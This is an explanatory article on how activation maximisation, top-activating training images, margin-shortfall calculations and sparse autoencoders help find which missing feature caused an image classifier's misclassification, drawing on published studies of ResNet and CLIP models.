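# Activation maximisation and training exemplars as tools for finding what a misclassified image lacks

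## What a classifier expects, and how an error can come from something missing

An image classifier is a program, nowadays a neural network, that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes such as "purse" or "hummingbird". Its makers train it on a large set of labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. No one specifies which parts of a photograph should count. The network can therefore come to depend on things that merely tend to appear with an object, and it may misclassify a clear picture because one of them is missing. Two sorts of image help identify what was missing. Training exemplars are photographs from the training set, chosen using the network's internal responses. Activation maximisation produces artificial images by adjusting the pixels until some part of the network responds as strongly as possible.

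In *Inceptionism*, a well-known example from Google, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated pictures of what a network had learned about various classes. They started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs. This produced a recognisable banana for "banana", but for "dumbbell" it produced dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

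If the guess is right, a photograph of a dumbbell lying on a gym floor lacks something that normally raises the "dumbbell" score, and another class may score higher. This is an inference, because the post reported no test on photographs of dumbbells by themselves. The synthesised pictures cannot settle the matter, because an arm in the picture suggests that arms raise the score, but not by how much. If the effect is small, the network could still recognise every dumbbell photographed without an arm.

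### From pixels to a score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers and passes through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the kind used in most research on these methods, each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each position. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and later layers respond to parts and whole objects. A *unit* is one neuron or one channel, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image.

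The layer that matters most here is the *penultimate layer*, the last one before the class scores. In ResNet-50, a much-studied convolutional network, each penultimate activation is the average of one channel over all positions, as Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, describe. The whole photograph has by then shrunk to 2,048 numbers. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the final step as

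f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

Here x is the image, φ_j(x) is the activation of penultimate unit j, w_kj is the weight of that unit in the score for class k, and b_k is a constant for the class. f_k(x) is the *logit* of class k, its score before a final formula turns all the scores into probabilities. That formula keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

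The *margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes, and it is negative when the network misclassifies the image. An invented example with three units shows how a missing feature can make the margin negative.

| Unit responds to | Weight for "dumbbell" | Weight for "barbell" | Activation, dumbbell in a hand | Activation, dumbbell on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
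| Metal discs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bar | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Forearm | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

With constants of zero, the dumbbell in a hand scores 3.7 for "dumbbell" and 3.2 for "barbell", a margin of +0.5. On the floor, it scores 2.5 and 2.9, a margin of −0.4. The activations for the discs and the bar are unchanged. The margin falls by 0.9, which is the forearm's activation times the difference between its two weights, so a feature with the same weight for both classes could disappear without changing the answer.

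In this invented network, the forearm is an *expectation* of the class "dumbbell", meaning a feature that raises the class's score when present, so images of the class without it score lower. A *missing-evidence error* is a misclassification that happens because such a feature is absent from the image or because the network fails to detect it.

Singla and colleagues distinguish a *spurious feature*, which only tends to occur alongside the class, such as food on a plate, from an *overemphasised* one, which is a legitimate part of the object but carries too much weight, such as a buckle on a purse. In their analysis, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of the training images labelled "purse", but 42% of those on which a buckle-like feature had a low activation. This is a correlation, and purses without buckles may also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

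Much of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and newer classifiers are often built differently. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a shift towards vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, though *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) notes that convolutional designs remain widely used. CLIP-style models learn from images paired with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. *From What to How* (2025) reports that they resist spurious correlations better than ordinary linear classifiers do, but not completely.

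### Two faults with one cause

If a network relies on a companion that usually appears with an object, it can miss the object when the companion is absent or report the object when only the companion is present.

The standard example of a missed object is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed three photographs of cows to a commercial tagging service. The service labelled the cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the two cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels, and the closest label was "mammal", for one of them. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing grass, which is plausible, but three photographs cannot establish it. The beach pictures also contain sea and sand, which may have raised the scores of other labels.

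Beery and colleagues' main experiment gives better evidence of the size of the problem, but no more specific evidence of its cause. They trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from other locations in the same region, with the same kinds of animals. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate for new locations was still more than double.

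Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, come closer to separating the loss of evidence for the correct class from the addition of evidence for other classes. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and put them on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, which lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. A black background contains little evidence for another class, so much of this drop probably comes from missing context, though a cut-out on black is also unlike anything in the training set. They then pasted objects into other scenes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones, and it dropped in all 35 models they tried, including vision transformers and CLIP.

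In one vision transformer, most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds were on images in which few patches carried evidence for the object. Changing the surroundings can therefore weaken the network's response to the object itself, whereas the dumbbell table held the discs and the bar fixed.

An unusual setting also doesn't prove that the setting caused the error. CounterAnimals divides animal photographs into those with common and uncommon backgrounds, and CLIP models do worse on the uncommon ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap remains after greying out the background and cropping to the animal, so something else about those pictures must make them harder.

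The opposite fault is a false alarm, as when ImageNet classifiers label a bird feeder with no bird near it "hummingbird". *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a similar case in a captioning network. Researchers synthesised images to make the network output a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch, and the images showed branches but no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

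Both faults can occur in the same model with the same companion. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that accept images by asking whether an object was in the picture. Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants that were not there seven times more often in street scenes than in random pictures. A later revision added Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, whose average recognition rate on one set of everyday photographs fell from 96.9% with the companion to 86.4% without it. This drop is probably a little overstated, because the study kept whichever candidate companion produced the largest gap for each object.

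The formula shows why the faults go together. If the class "fire hydrant" gives a positive weight to units that respond to streets, a street raises the score whether or not it contains a hydrant, and a hydrant in a warehouse doesn't get that increase. But the two faults require different amounts of dependence on the companion feature. To cause a false alarm, the feature has to raise the class's score above every other class's without the object. To cause a miss, its absence only has to lower the score by more than the margin, which may be tiny on a difficult photograph. A feature can therefore cause many misses and hardly any false alarms. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful only when it triggers the class by itself, so a list of harmful features by their definition would omit some that matter for misses.

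Misses are also harder to diagnose than false alarms, because you can point to the cause of a false alarm in the image, while the cause of a miss is absent from it. Exemplars and synthesised images are therefore most useful for diagnosing misses.

### Why a heatmap of the failed image falls short

The usual first step in explaining a classifier's answer is an *attribution map*, a heatmap of the pixels that counted for or against a score. One simple version computes, for each pixel, how much the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. In every version, each value belongs to something in the photograph. For the cow on the beach, the map has values for the cow, sand and water, but none for grass, because the photograph contains no grass. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) write in *What is Missing?* that attribution methods "by construction" highlight only features that the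 input contains.

A map can still give a hint. If it keeps track of sign, it may mark the sand as evidence against "cow", but Hesse and colleagues note that many methods keep only the size of each value and discard the sign. Even a clear negative mark on the sand would not reveal that grass would have helped. Two networks could produce much the same heatmap for this photograph, one of them relying heavily on grass and the other on a side view of the animal. To tell them apart, one has to look at images other than the failed one. (A network can also treat a feature's absence as evidence in its own right, which is a different problem.)

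### Three kinds of image to look at instead

*Top-activating training images* are the training photographs that activate a chosen unit most strongly. If they all show buckles, the unit probably has something to do with buckles. This isn't certain, because different things can appear together in the same photographs. *Learned Features* points out that when the top images show a dog and a tennis ball, the unit may be responding to either or to both.

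*Nearest training images* are the training photographs whose penultimate activations are closest to those of the failed photograph. The search starts from that photograph rather than from a unit, and it shows which pictures the network represents as most similar to it. For the dumbbell on the floor, the nearest images labelled "dumbbell" might all show hands. That would make the missing arm a possible cause of the error but wouldn't confirm it, since those images will also differ from the failed photograph in other ways.

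*Synthesised images*, such as the dumbbells with arms, come from activation maximisation, which searches for the pattern that would drive a given unit or logit as high as possible. Their contents don't depend on what photographers tend to include in the frame, so, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues, optimisation can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. But the images are less realistic than photographs. An unconstrained search tends to produce noise that raises the score but looks like nothing recognisable, and the constraints that make the picture legible also influence what appears in it.

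## Checking whether missing evidence caused the error

Almost any photograph lacks something that its class usually has. If you begin by looking at exemplars or synthesised images, you will probably find a missing feature, even if its absence had nothing to do with the error. The procedure therefore starts by considering other possible causes of the error.

| Possible cause | Usual sign |
|---|---|
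| The label is wrong or ambiguous | A person sees the predicted class in the picture, or cannot see the labelled one |
| The picture contains strong evidence for another class | Units that favour the predicted class have unusually high activations |
| A feature is absent from the picture | A unit that favours the correct class has an unusually low activation, and a person cannot find the feature either |
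| A feature is present, but the network does not register it | The activation is just as low, but a person can see the feature |
| The network registers a feature but gives it little weight | The activation is normal, but the unit adds little to the margin |

Absent and unregistered features both count as missing evidence, and several of these causes can operate on the same photograph.

### Ruling out a bad label

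The first step is to check the label, because a wrong label makes every later step misleading. In ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use for testing, one picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A network that answers "suspension bridge" is right but would be scored as wrong. The picture lacks the usual features of a pier, but finding this would not explain the apparent error, which comes from the label.

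Such cases are common. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel the whole set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes.

Wrong labels are even more common among the images that a network misclassifies. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used this relabelling to check the errors of 66 classifiers. Of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of those that all 66 misclassified, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. If many different models misclassify an image, it is sensible to suspect the label before the models. The new labels are also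 uncertain, since two independent relabelling efforts disagree on 14% of the images about whether the original label is right.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks such explanations in order, from mild to severe. It first accepts answers that overlap with the label, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, and answers that name another object in the picture. It then checks whether the error involves very similar classes, an object outside ImageNet's list, an atypical example, or classes that often appear together. It counts any remaining errors as unexplained failures.

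By design, the program has no heading for errors in which the network misses an object because a companion feature is absent, so those errors must fall under other headings. For example, a dumbbell called a barbell would probably count as confusion between similar classes, even if the missing forearm caused the error. The headings mostly describe how the wrong answer relates to the label, and a missing feature can cause errors under several of them.

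### What the picture itself can show

Evidence for another class is the easiest cause of an error to see. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, trained a small network to find the smallest part of a photograph that preserves a classifier's answer and its internal activations. For a wooden toilet seat that the classifier called a paint brush, this part was almost entirely the decorative print on the seat. For a stinkhorn mushroom that it called a goldfish, the part included much of the background. The print explains why the classifier answered "paint brush", but not why "toilet seat" scored so low, which could be because the picture lacked something.

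Absent features are a plausible cause of many errors. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate fell from 88.0% with a usual companion in view to 67.6% without it. Averages like these make the explanation more likely in general, but they don't identify which images it applies to.

It is harder to show that the network missed a feature that is in the image. One common check is to enlarge part of the photograph and see whether the classification changes. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that enlarging and cropping raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks of this kind misclassify them. This suggests that some of the objects were too small for the network to recognise.

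Finding a crop that corrects the prediction proves little when many crops are tried. Guo tried 324 crops on each image that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. At least one crop led the model to predict the assigned label for 90% of the correctly labelled images, but also for 78% of the wrongly labelled ones. Cropping also removes surroundings that may have favoured another class, so even a real improvement has more than one possible explanation.

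### Calculating the shortfall

The linear last layer allows a more exact comparison. Let k be the correct class and p the class that the network predicted. From the formula for the logits, the margin of the failed image x is

m(x) = f_k(x) − f_p(x) = Σ_j (w_kj − w_pj) φ_j(x) + b_k − b_p

Now take the images of class k that the network classifies correctly, and let φ̄_j be the average activation of unit j on them. Because the formula is linear, putting φ̄_j in place of φ_j(x) gives exactly the average margin of those images over p, which we can call m̄. (This keeps p as the rival throughout, even for images on which some other class came second.) Subtracting one from the other removes the constants:

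m̄ − m(x) = Σ_j (w_kj − w_pj)(φ̄_j − φ_j(x))

Each term is one unit's contribution to the drop in margin, and the terms add up to the whole drop. This is ordinary arithmetic, not a published method, and it comes with no figures for how often it leads to the right diagnosis.

A unit's contribution is positive if the unit favours the correct class and is less active than usual (missing evidence), or if it favours the predicted class and is more active than usual (extra evidence for the predicted class). The contribution is negative if the unit helped the correct class more than it usually does.

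In this invented example, a network with four units misclassifies a purse as a backpack. The constants for the two classes are equal.

| Unit responds to | Weight for "purse" minus weight for "backpack" | Average activation, correctly classified purses | Activation, failed image | Contribution to the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Handle | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
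| Leather | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Padded strap | −1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The average margin is 3 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.2. For the failed image it is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.8 = −0.2, a drop of 4.4. Missing evidence from the buckle unit accounts for 2.8 of the drop, extra evidence for "backpack" from the strap unit for 1.5, and the handle for 0.1.

Restoring the buckle unit to its average would raise the margin to 2.6, and restoring the strap unit to its average would raise it to 1.3. Either change alone would put "purse" back ahead of "backpack", so the error depended on both the weak buckle and the strong strap. The missing buckle made the largest contribution, but it was not the sole cause. Restoring the handle unit would leave the margin at −0.1 and the answer wrong.

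The low buckle activation could mean that the purse has no buckle or that it has one the network didn't detect, and only someone looking at the photograph can tell which. The calculation also can't show whether a feature has too little weight. The leather unit is exactly as active as usual, so its contribution is zero whatever its weight.

Averages can mislead as well. Suppose half of the correctly classified purses have a buckle activation of 3 and the other half have 0. The average is still 1.5, but an activation of 0.1 is ordinary, because half of the correctly classified purses have almost the same value. It therefore helps to check where the failed image falls among the correctly classified ones, as well as how far it is from their average.

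In a real network, the missing evidence may also be spread over hundreds of units. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept only the ten units with the largest weights for each class in a ResNet-50, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. Using only the other units, it still reached 55.2%. A list of the few largest contributions could therefore omit a good part of what decided the answer.

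To fix this, they trained a new last layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving about 20 to 30 units per class. This sparse layer was 72.2% accurate, and 69.8% accurate with only the ten largest weights per class. A shortfall calculated from it should be much easier to read, but the new layer makes a slightly different classifier, which may not make the same mistakes as the original.

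With the sparse layer, Wong and colleagues could correct over 30% of the errors by setting a single unit to zero. They also showed people synthesised images for the most active feature of the predicted class, without naming any classes. People judged that this feature was present in about 70% of the misclassified photographs, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. Extra evidence for the wrong class is therefore common, but something may also have been missing from those photographs. In the purse example, setting the strap unit to zero corrects the answer even though the buckle unit stays at 0.1.

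### Errors in the encoder and errors in the head

Engineers often divide a classifier into an *encoder*, which turns the photograph into activations, and a *head*, which turns the activations into class scores. If the encoder's output contains enough information to recognise the object, the error comes from the head.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to test for this in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. They studied a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ten classes such as "truck", "ship" and "frog". First they fitted a linear map from the ResNet18's activations to CLIP's internal representation. CLIP then classified each misclassified image twice, once from the photograph and once from the mapped activations. They called the mistake a head error if CLIP was right both times, and an encoder error if it was right only from the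 photograph.

The ResNet18 misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly from the photograph, and the method attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. For one ship image, CLIP classified the translated activations as "frog", which points to the encoder. For another, it classified them as "ship" although the ResNet18 had classified the image as "dog", which points to the head.

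To check the method, the researchers planted faults by randomising some of the weights. When the faults were throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When the faults were in the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. It did much worse when the researchers damaged only one block of layers inside the encoder, attributing 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the undamaged head. The method seems able to detect widespread damage, but the split between 61 and 84 may be quite inaccurate. That split also comes from one network and one small set of classes, and the translation between the two models is imperfect.

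A head error can also be a missing-evidence error, even though it may look like a feature with too little weight. With the dumbbell on the gym floor, the encoder registers the discs and the bar, which might be enough for CLIP to recognise a dumbbell. But the network's own head gives so much weight to forearms that, without one in the image, it answers "barbell". Hu and colleagues' method would call this a head error, although the forearm's absence changed the answer. This label shows where a repair might work, but not whether evidence was missing.

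Another way to test the head is to keep the encoder and train new final weights. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, explain that this helps only if the network has learned the genuine features of each class but its last layer gives too much weight to spurious ones. In their experiments, the benefit came mainly from retraining on data with a better balance of common and rare combinations, such as water birds photographed over land. If the new weights classify the failed image correctly, its activations must have contained enough information to do so. The image has to stay out of the retraining data, since otherwise the new weights could be fitted to it.

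### Which concepts fade when CLIP fails

CLIP classifies a photograph by picking the class description whose vector points in the direction most similar to the photograph's, rather than by using a trained last layer for a fixed list of classes. The shortfall calculation still works if the description vectors are used as the weights and the image vectors all have the same length, but the individual numbers in an image vector may not correspond to anything recognisable. A *sparse autoencoder* can address this by re-expressing a network's activations as a combination of many learned directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time.

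Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, used one to predict when CLIP-style models will fail. CLIP's vision encoder holds a vector z for each patch of the image. From the second-to-last layer, their autoencoder computes the latent activations

h = ReLU(Wᵀz)

where W is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are 49,152 latents. The system averages each latent's activation over all patches, keeps the 300 highest averages and sets the rest to zero. A five-layer network then sorts the image into one of four outcomes: a correct answer, an error on an ordinary image, an error on a corrupted image, or an error caused by a deliberate attack.

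Training had three stages:

1. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct the patch vectors from its latents, with a penalty on the total activation to keep most latents at zero.
2. The researchers froze the autoencoder and trained the five-layer network to predict the four outcomes.
3. They trained both parts together, so that the latents themselves became more useful for predicting failure.

The images came from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. The corruptions were noise, blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. The attacks either slightly changed pixels across the whole image or added a conspicuous patch. The results below use AUROC, the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would give 50%.

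| Images | Accuracy, four outcomes | AUROC | AUROC of the best earlier method | False-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 93.9% | 91.7% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 64.6% |

These are the best scores in the comparison, but the last column shows that the system is still unreliable on individual ImageNet pictures. The results are for CLIP-B/16, and on three other models the ImageNet AUROC was only 70.5% to 75.0%. The autoencoder seems to matter, because using raw patch vectors instead gave an ImageNet AUROC of 64.6%, and omitting the third training stage gave 70.2%. Keeping all 49,152 latents was slightly worse than keeping 300, so a small share of them carries most of the useful information.

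The results about the latents themselves are more interesting for diagnosing missing evidence. Ma and colleagues looked at the ten images that activate each latent most. They classed a latent as class-specific if these images came mostly from one class or a few, and as ambiguous or related to style if they came from many. They then took the 1,000 latents most often active in each of the four outcomes.

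| Outcome | Class-specific latents | Ambiguous or style-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 703 | 297 |
| Error on an ordinary image | 586 | 414 |
| Error on a corrupted image | 616 | 384 |
| Error caused by an attack | 627 | 373 |

All three kinds of failure had 11 to 17% fewer class-specific latents. In corrupted pictures of triumphal arches, for example, a latent whose top images show the underside of an arch dropped out of the most active group, as did a latent for open-topped two-door cars in pictures of sports cars. In both cases the object was still in the picture, so the network seems to have failed to register these features.

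We would expect this pattern if missing evidence often caused failures, but it only weakly supports that conclusion. "Class-specific" means specific to any class, including the wrong one, so the counts don't show how much evidence for the correct class disappeared. They also describe groups of images, and a particular error may not follow the trend. Errors on ordinary images are identified using the datasets' original labels, and by Guo's count over a quarter of a ResNet-50's apparent errors on ImageNet are labelling mistakes. Finally, the third training stage had shaped the latents to distinguish failures from correct answers, which may have exaggerated the difference.

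Ma and colleagues also tried to correct errors as they happened. For images that seemed to contain an attack, they slid a rectangular mask across the picture until the predicted chance of a correct answer rose above 0.85, then had CLIP classify the masked image. This corrected 81.2% of the failures that patches caused on ImageNet. In a second experiment, they took an image of a truck that CLIP had classified as an automobile, set the latents associated with "automobile" to zero, and rebuilt CLIP's internal vectors from the rest. CLIP's answer changed to "truck", but they report this for only one image.

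Both corrections remove evidence for the wrong class, and neither restores the class-specific latents that had faded. In the purse example, they remove the evidence from the strap but don't restore the evidence from the buckle. Their success is consistent with missing evidence having caused the error, but doesn't test whether it did.

Switching off latents also might not work as well on other images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a network that identifies aircraft types. Blurring the parts of a picture where selected latents were active weakened the network's evidence more than blurring random parts did. Suppressing the latents directly had a much smaller effect and didn't change the network's final answers. Evidently, a latent can be active where important evidence lies while carrying little of that evidence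 itself.

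## Looking at the training images that activate a unit most

Units in a real network have only numbers, unlike those in the invented purse example, which had names such as "buckle" and "padded strap". The buckle-like feature that Singla and colleagues found is unit 1456 of 2,048, and someone had to work out what it responds to. The usual way to do this is to look at the training photographs that activate the unit most.

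You run the training set through the network once, store each photograph's penultimate-layer activations, and sort the photographs from highest to lowest activation of the unit with the largest shortfall. Then you look for something the first few have in common, such as a buckle, and check whether the misclassified photograph lacks it or the network didn't detect it.

Unit 1456 comes from a second ResNet-50, separate from the network whose errors Singla and colleagues were studying. This second network is a *robust model*, trained to keep its predictions the same under small worst-case changes to the input. People find the features of robust models easier to recognise, but the failing network may not use the same features, so Singla and colleagues treat them as attributes of the photographs. The shortfall calculation requires the failing network's own units.

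### Telling apart things that appear together

In one example from Singla and colleagues, the photographs that most activate a unit all contain sky, water and ground, and any of the three could be the cause. To narrow this down, they added a heatmap to each photograph. They took the unit's map before the averaging step, rescaled its values to between 0 and 1, and enlarged it to the size of the photograph. The bright areas were on the ground. These heatmaps can mark the feature, unlike a heatmap of the misclassified photograph, because the photographs they are made from probably contain it.

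Heatmaps don't always show which feature a unit responds to. For another unit, the top images showed monkeys, and the heatmap was brightest on the body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third. Singla and colleagues then adjusted the photographs' pixels over 500 steps to raise the unit's activation while limiting the total change. This made the limbs and tail more prominent, which suggests that the unit responds to them. They call the result a "feature attack". The method depends on a robust model, since the same procedure on an ordinary network mostly produces noise or changes too slight to see.

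They tested all three views (the top six images, the heatmaps and the altered images) on 312 crowd workers. The workers saw 1,200 visualisations, nearly all of them assessed by five people, and gave 5,971 answers. Asked which of the two additions to the plain photographs helped most, they chose as follows:

| Most useful addition | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 43% |
| Altered images | 18% |
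| Both | 32% |
| Neither | 7% |

A majority of workers chose "neither" for only about 11 of the 1,200 features. For more than 800, the average ratings for ease of understanding and confidence were both above 3. But these are opinions about the pictures, and a worker can be confident and wrong about what a unit responds to. The heatmaps are still the better place to start, since they take little compute and don't require a robust model.

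Singla and colleagues also gave the pictures to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, each of whom examined two groups of errors. Ten could describe the features in both groups. The other four had trouble with one group, either because a feature seemed to cover several things, such as sky and wires, or because they couldn't see how a photograph's appearance related to its activation. They wanted more than five examples.

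### Which photographs to retrieve

More examples from the very top of the ranking may not help much. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) ranked ImageNet's validation photographs by the "Siberian husky" logit of a ResNet18. The highest-scoring photograph came from a different class, "dogsled". Photographs with several dogs also scored extremely high, as did some with snowy backgrounds, which you could easily miss if you looked only at the first result. To avoid this, they divide the dataset into blocks and take the top photograph from each. Smaller blocks give more photographs and a wider range of activations.

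The husky example is also a reason to search the whole training set. If you searched only images of purses, every top image for unit 1456 would show a purse, and you couldn't easily tell whether the unit responds to buckles or to one style of purse. If belts and shoes with buckles also ranked high in the full search, buckles would be the better explanation.

A search within the class is still useful because it shows what form the feature usually takes there. It also removes irrelevant photographs when the network uses a unit for several classes. One of the practitioners concluded that the network used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas, so someone investigating a missed spatula could search only the spatula images and leave out the zebras.

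Moderate activations can matter too. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out that automatic methods for describing units tend to use only the highest 0.5% of activations. They divided each unit's activations into several ranges and searched for the best description of each range. The descriptions changed from range to range, and the network used more than one range in its decisions. Suppose the correctly classified purses have a buckle activation of about 1.5, while the top images in the whole training set reach 6. The photographs to examine are then those near 1.5, which might show plain metal clasps.

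Images that activate a unit weakly are particularly relevant to finding what a misclassified image lacks, because that image is one of them. Singla and colleagues looked at a random selection of misclassified purses with low activations on unit 1456 and saw no buckle in any of them. This supports the interpretation that the unit responds to buckles more than the top images could alone.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much such contrasts help. They worked with sparse autoencoder latents and used GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, as the judge. The judge first received an explanation of a latent. It then saw two new photographs, similar overall but with very different activations of that latent, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for DINOv3, a vision transformer,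 on two sets of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet:

| Explanation given to the judge | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Low-activation images raised accuracy by about six or seven points on birds and cars and two on ImageNet. To make the reconstructions, Gu and colleagues raised or lowered the latent inside the network and used a decoder to turn the result back into a picture, which shows what changes with the latent. In one case, it was unclear from the top images whether a latent represented a bird's tail feathers, its pose or flight. Raising the latent turned the tail white. Reconstructions improved accuracy in seven of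 the eight combinations of network and dataset, though by less than low-activation images did. The judge was a model, so the gains for people could be different.

The ranking also depends on how you reduce a channel's activation map to a single number. An average favours patterns that cover much of the photograph, while a maximum favours small, strong ones such as a buckle. To measure what a misclassified image lacks in a ResNet-50, you need the average, because the last layer receives each channel's average.

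*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes another problem with summing a channel's activations. If activations can be negative, a photograph with features both for and against a concept may rank low because the positive and negative values cancel. The paper proposes ranking photographs by a unit's relevance to the output instead of its activation. The two rankings should agree for a penultimate unit with a positive weight to the class, because its contribution to the logit is its activation times that fixed weight, but they can differ in earlier layers.

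### Units that respond to several things

Sometimes the top images have nothing obvious in common. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) found that the top activations of a ResNet-50's units split into distinct groups more often in later layers than in earlier ones. This is a problem for the shortfall calculation, which applies to the penultimate layer. Earlier layers are not a good substitute, because the class weights don't apply to them directly and the edges and textures they detect are harder to connect with a missing object.

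Bağcı and colleagues split such a unit into subunits. For each place in the training images where the unit is highly active, they calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. They group places with similar contributions, on the assumption that dogs and violins activate the unit through different inputs, and divide the unit's incoming weights among the subunits, one per group. The subunits' outputs add up exactly to the original unit's output before its final nonlinear step, so the network behaves as before. You can then retrieve the training images that activate each subunit most and check which subunit has unusually low activation on the misclassified photograph.

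### Finding combined directions within a class

The opposite problem is a feature spread over many units, none of which stands out. Neuhaus and colleagues address this with *class-wise neural PCA*, which looks for combinations of units that vary together among the training images of one class. PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. For class k, the method has four steps:

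1. Multiply each penultimate activation by its weight for the class, giving ψ_kj(x) = w_kj φ_j(x). These weighted activations and the constant b_k add up to the logit.
2. Calculate the average of each weighted activation over the training images of class k, written ψ̄_kj, and subtract it.
3. Find the direction v_1 along which the remaining differences vary most, then the direction v_2 that varies most among those at right angles to v_1, and so on. Each direction has length 1 and is called a component.
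4. Calculate how much each component l contributes to the logit of an image x:

α_l(x) = (Σ_j v_lj) × Σ_j v_lj (ψ_kj(x) − ψ̄_kj)

The second sum measures how far the image lies from the class average along the component. The first converts that distance into a change in the logit. Because the components together cover every possible direction, nothing is lost:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + Σ_j ψ̄_kj + b_k

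The last two terms are the same for every image and sum to the average logit of the class's training images. The contributions therefore add up to the difference between this image's logit and that average.

Suppose an invented network has two units and a component v = (0.6, 0.8). On a failed photograph, the weighted activations are 3 and 4 below average. The distance along the component is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × (−4) = −5, and its contribution is (0.6 + 0.8) × (−5) = −7, which is the whole drop in the logit. The component combines the two shortfalls into one item, with one set of top images to inspect.

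A component with a large negative contribution on a misclassified photograph may therefore represent evidence that the photograph lacks. Neuhaus and colleagues designed the method to find features that cause false alarms, and did not test this use. Their formula covers only the correct class's logit. To cover the margin between the correct and predicted classes, you could replace the correct class's weights with the differences between the two classes' weights. The algebra is the same, but they report no results for that version.

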